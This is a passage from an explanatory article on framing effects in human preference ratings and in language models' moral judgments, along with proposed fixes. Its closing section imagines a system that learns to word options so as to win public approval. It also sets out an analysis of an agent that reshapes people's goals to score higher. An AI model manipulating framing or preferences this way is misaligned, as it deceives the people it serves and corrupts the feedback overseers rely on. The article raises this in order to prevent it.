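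In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of ratings, each from a single annotator who had judged two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave the maximum rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown. The 281 pairs involve only three pairs of prompts, so the 17% may not apply to other material. Annotators also didn't rate the same prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of the difference the wording caused.

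Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this pattern could arise even if consistent annotators were no more careful than the others. Ghafouri and colleagues have not yet shown that removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

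Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator and each item doesn't tell the two apart. The disease problem supports their argument, because a model with a term for the frame predicts both groups' answers perfectly and still can't separate the preference from the distortion.

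A reward model's rankings could be unstable even if its annotators were consistent. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes how a reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses after a rewording that preserves their meaning, though people would still rank them the same way.

### Framing effects in language models

Chatbots now give moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the paper's four studies. The first gave 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend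 doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" versions of everyday dilemmas averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a tendency to answer "no", whether that meant agreement or disagreement.

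The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version tuned to be a chatbot showed strong biases, but the original version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. This evidence comes from a single model family, but it suggests that human feedback can introduce new inconsistencies as well as absorb existing ones. Maier concludes that developers can't detect these biases just by asking people how good a model's responses are. A person who rates one answer can't see that the model would contradict it if someone reversed the question.

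Those four models are now several generations old. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas and analyzed more than 1.3 million answers. A "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options, so Huang varied the three separately. Every setup had at least one measurable bias.

On Huang's scale, where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total bias of 0.91 toward "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but with neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 toward whichever verdict was affirmative. Consistent answers to a question and its reverse are therefore not enough to show that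 a model has a settled judgment. Extended reasoning reduced some of these biases and left others in place.

Huang also fitted a logistic model with a shift for the form of the question, much like the one for the disease problem. He estimated each tested model's position separately, from ratings on several scales, so he didn't have to infer both the position and the shift from the same yes-or-no answers. The biases were largest in dilemmas where a model's ratings were nearly balanced and disappeared where they strongly favored one side. A test made up only of dilemmas of the second kind would therefore make almost any model look consistent.

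These studies varied the question but not the description of the outcomes. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) instead described outcomes as gains or losses in scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each model answered every version many times. In some conditions, it could first open up to four information cards about the options, covering details such as costs, timing and side effects. The table shows how often the models chose the sure option without cards, and how the gap between the gain and loss versions changed with four cards.

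| Model | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap in percentage points | Gap with four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, five of the six gaps are well above the 20 to 30 points usual in people. But none of these models is among the most capable of late 2026, and Chandramouli and Gernand had them answer without extended reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models are less affected by framing than conversational models and tend to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Like Yudkowsky's rule for saving lives, choosing this way doesn't settle the original disease problem, because both options have the same expected number of survivors.

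Framing can also affect a model's advice when the model is not choosing between a certainty and a gamble. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that stating the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the type of recommendation in 37% of matched comparisons, and in 34% when the prompts were more conversational. The average shift in risk between the frames was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%.

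Models may have learned the classic result from their training text, which includes many discussions of the disease problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) offers a hint of this in its study of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option. In the original version of a framing task, the loss frame raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points. In an edited version, the loss frame lowered it by about 11 points. A general dislike of losses would not easily explain this reversal, but recognizing a famous problem might. Jev also chose the sure option almost every time in the loss frame, so recording only its choices would have missed most of the effect.

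### Models in place of human respondents

If models answered as people do, researchers could use them to test questions cheaply or to replace annotators. Developers already use language models to judge other models' responses. But a model can match people in the size of its framing effect and still differ in how often it chooses the sure option. Gemini showed a gap of 27 points, which is typical of people, but it chose the sure option 70% of the time in the loss frame, compared with 41% of people in the 1999 meta-analysis of disease-type problems.

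Chandramouli and Gernand also gave their scenarios to 198 students. When the students opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 19 points more often in the gain frame. This gap was smaller than any model's gap without cards, but the comparison is rough because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw the same topic in both frames.

Asking one model the same question a thousand times shows how much that model's answers vary, which may not resemble how much people differ from one another. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* concludes that none of the models it tested was fully human-like in risky choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to formatting changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims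 about how closely models agree with people do not hold up.

Models could still help researchers find questions whose wording might matter before they ask people. But using models instead of human annotators for training would replace human framing effects with less familiar ones, and would introduce other biases, such as a bias toward answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues did not find in people.

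### Better questions and better records

The easiest improvement is to give each respondent a randomly chosen frame and record which one they saw. A system can then report the result for each frame instead of combining them into one percentage. Without that record, nobody can tell later that the answers conflicted, although the record does not show which answer to follow.

Asking the same person a question again, both in the same words and in different words, would help separate random changes in their answers from framing effects. Repeating every question would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch annotators whose standards change over time. These checks work best for questions with an agreed answer. When annotators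 change their ratings on a moral question, an audit can reveal the change but not which rating was right.

For language models, Huang recommends dropping the yes-or-no format. When models gave their decisions in their own words and other models classified the answers, 97.5% of the answers expressed a clear choice. Two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. Free-form answers remove biases toward a word or a position, but they would not remove an effect of "saved" and "die", because those words are part of the problem.

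More information or more thought might weaken that effect. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, four cards reduced the gap in five of the six models. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Since the models already chose the sure option nearly every time in the gain frame, any new reason to choose it would narrow the gap, even if the models were still just as sensitive to wording. A fairer test would include cards that favor the gamble. Among people, the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were no less affected by framing when told to reflect. Longer deliberation might weaken the effect, though it could also create a preference instead of revealing one.

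Some systems use active learning, which saves time by choosing each question based on earlier answers. They often pick close cases, where people in the kidney studies changed their answers most. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated respondents who changed their minds partway through. Active learning sometimes recovered quickly. But when the change was drastic and the cases had many features, it did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using outdated answers.

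### Leaving some options unranked

A system could also apply a rule like Bernheim and Rangel's, ranking one option above another only if people prefer it in every frame. It would leave the two programs in the disease problem unranked, but could still rank a program that saved all 600 people for certain above both. A standard reward model can't leave options unranked in this way, because it gives each option a single score and so ranks every pair that doesn't tie exactly. It would need to give each option a range of scores instead.

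The system's ranking would depend on the sample. Among the US adults who read DeKay's standard descriptions, 76% chose the sure option in the gain frame and about 53% chose it in the loss frame. The system would rank the sure option first because it led in both frames. But with only 118 people, the 53% share could easily have fallen below half, so a sensible rule would require a clear lead in each frame.

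Someone also has to decide which frames count. If the list includes every possible wording, few options will stay ranked, but if it is too short, the system will miss real conflicts. Unranked options still require a decision, which the software could pass to officials accountable for the result. That would be impractical for a chatbot that has to choose its next sentence.

### Keeping the system from choosing the frame

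The risks are greater when the same system writes the questions and learns from the answers. Suppose a health department rewards its software for recommending programs that the public approves of. Without stating anything false, the software could learn to describe the sure program in terms of lives saved whenever that program was easier to deliver, and then record 72% approval.

Armstrong and Mindermann analyze an extreme version of this, in which an agent can change what a person pursues, for example through propaganda or brain surgery. Suppose the agent would score 10 points by the person's original goals if it left the person alone. Changing the person would score 9 points by those goals, but 200 by a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the new goal is what the person really wants, changing them has an expected score of (0.99 × 9) + (0.01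 × 200) = 10.91. The agent would therefore interfere even though it is almost sure that the original goals are the real ones.

They propose that an agent overrides people's preferences when it puts them in situations where their behavior serves those preferences badly. This definition works for brain surgery, but it requires an independent account of what people want. In the disease problem, the gain frame would be the manipulation if people really prefer the gamble, but if they really prefer the sure option, the manipulation would be the loss frame.

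A procedural rule avoids that problem. Developers could write both versions of a question in advance, assign them at random, and give the learning system no influence over which version a person sees. They could also avoid rewarding the system for approval it gained through its own wording.

This is harder for a chatbot, because it writes its own explanation of the options in each conversation. Developers could check for slanted wording by rewriting a sample of those explanations in the opposite frame and showing each version to a separate group of new people. If approval regularly fell with the new wording, they would know not to treat the original answers as evidence of what people wanted.
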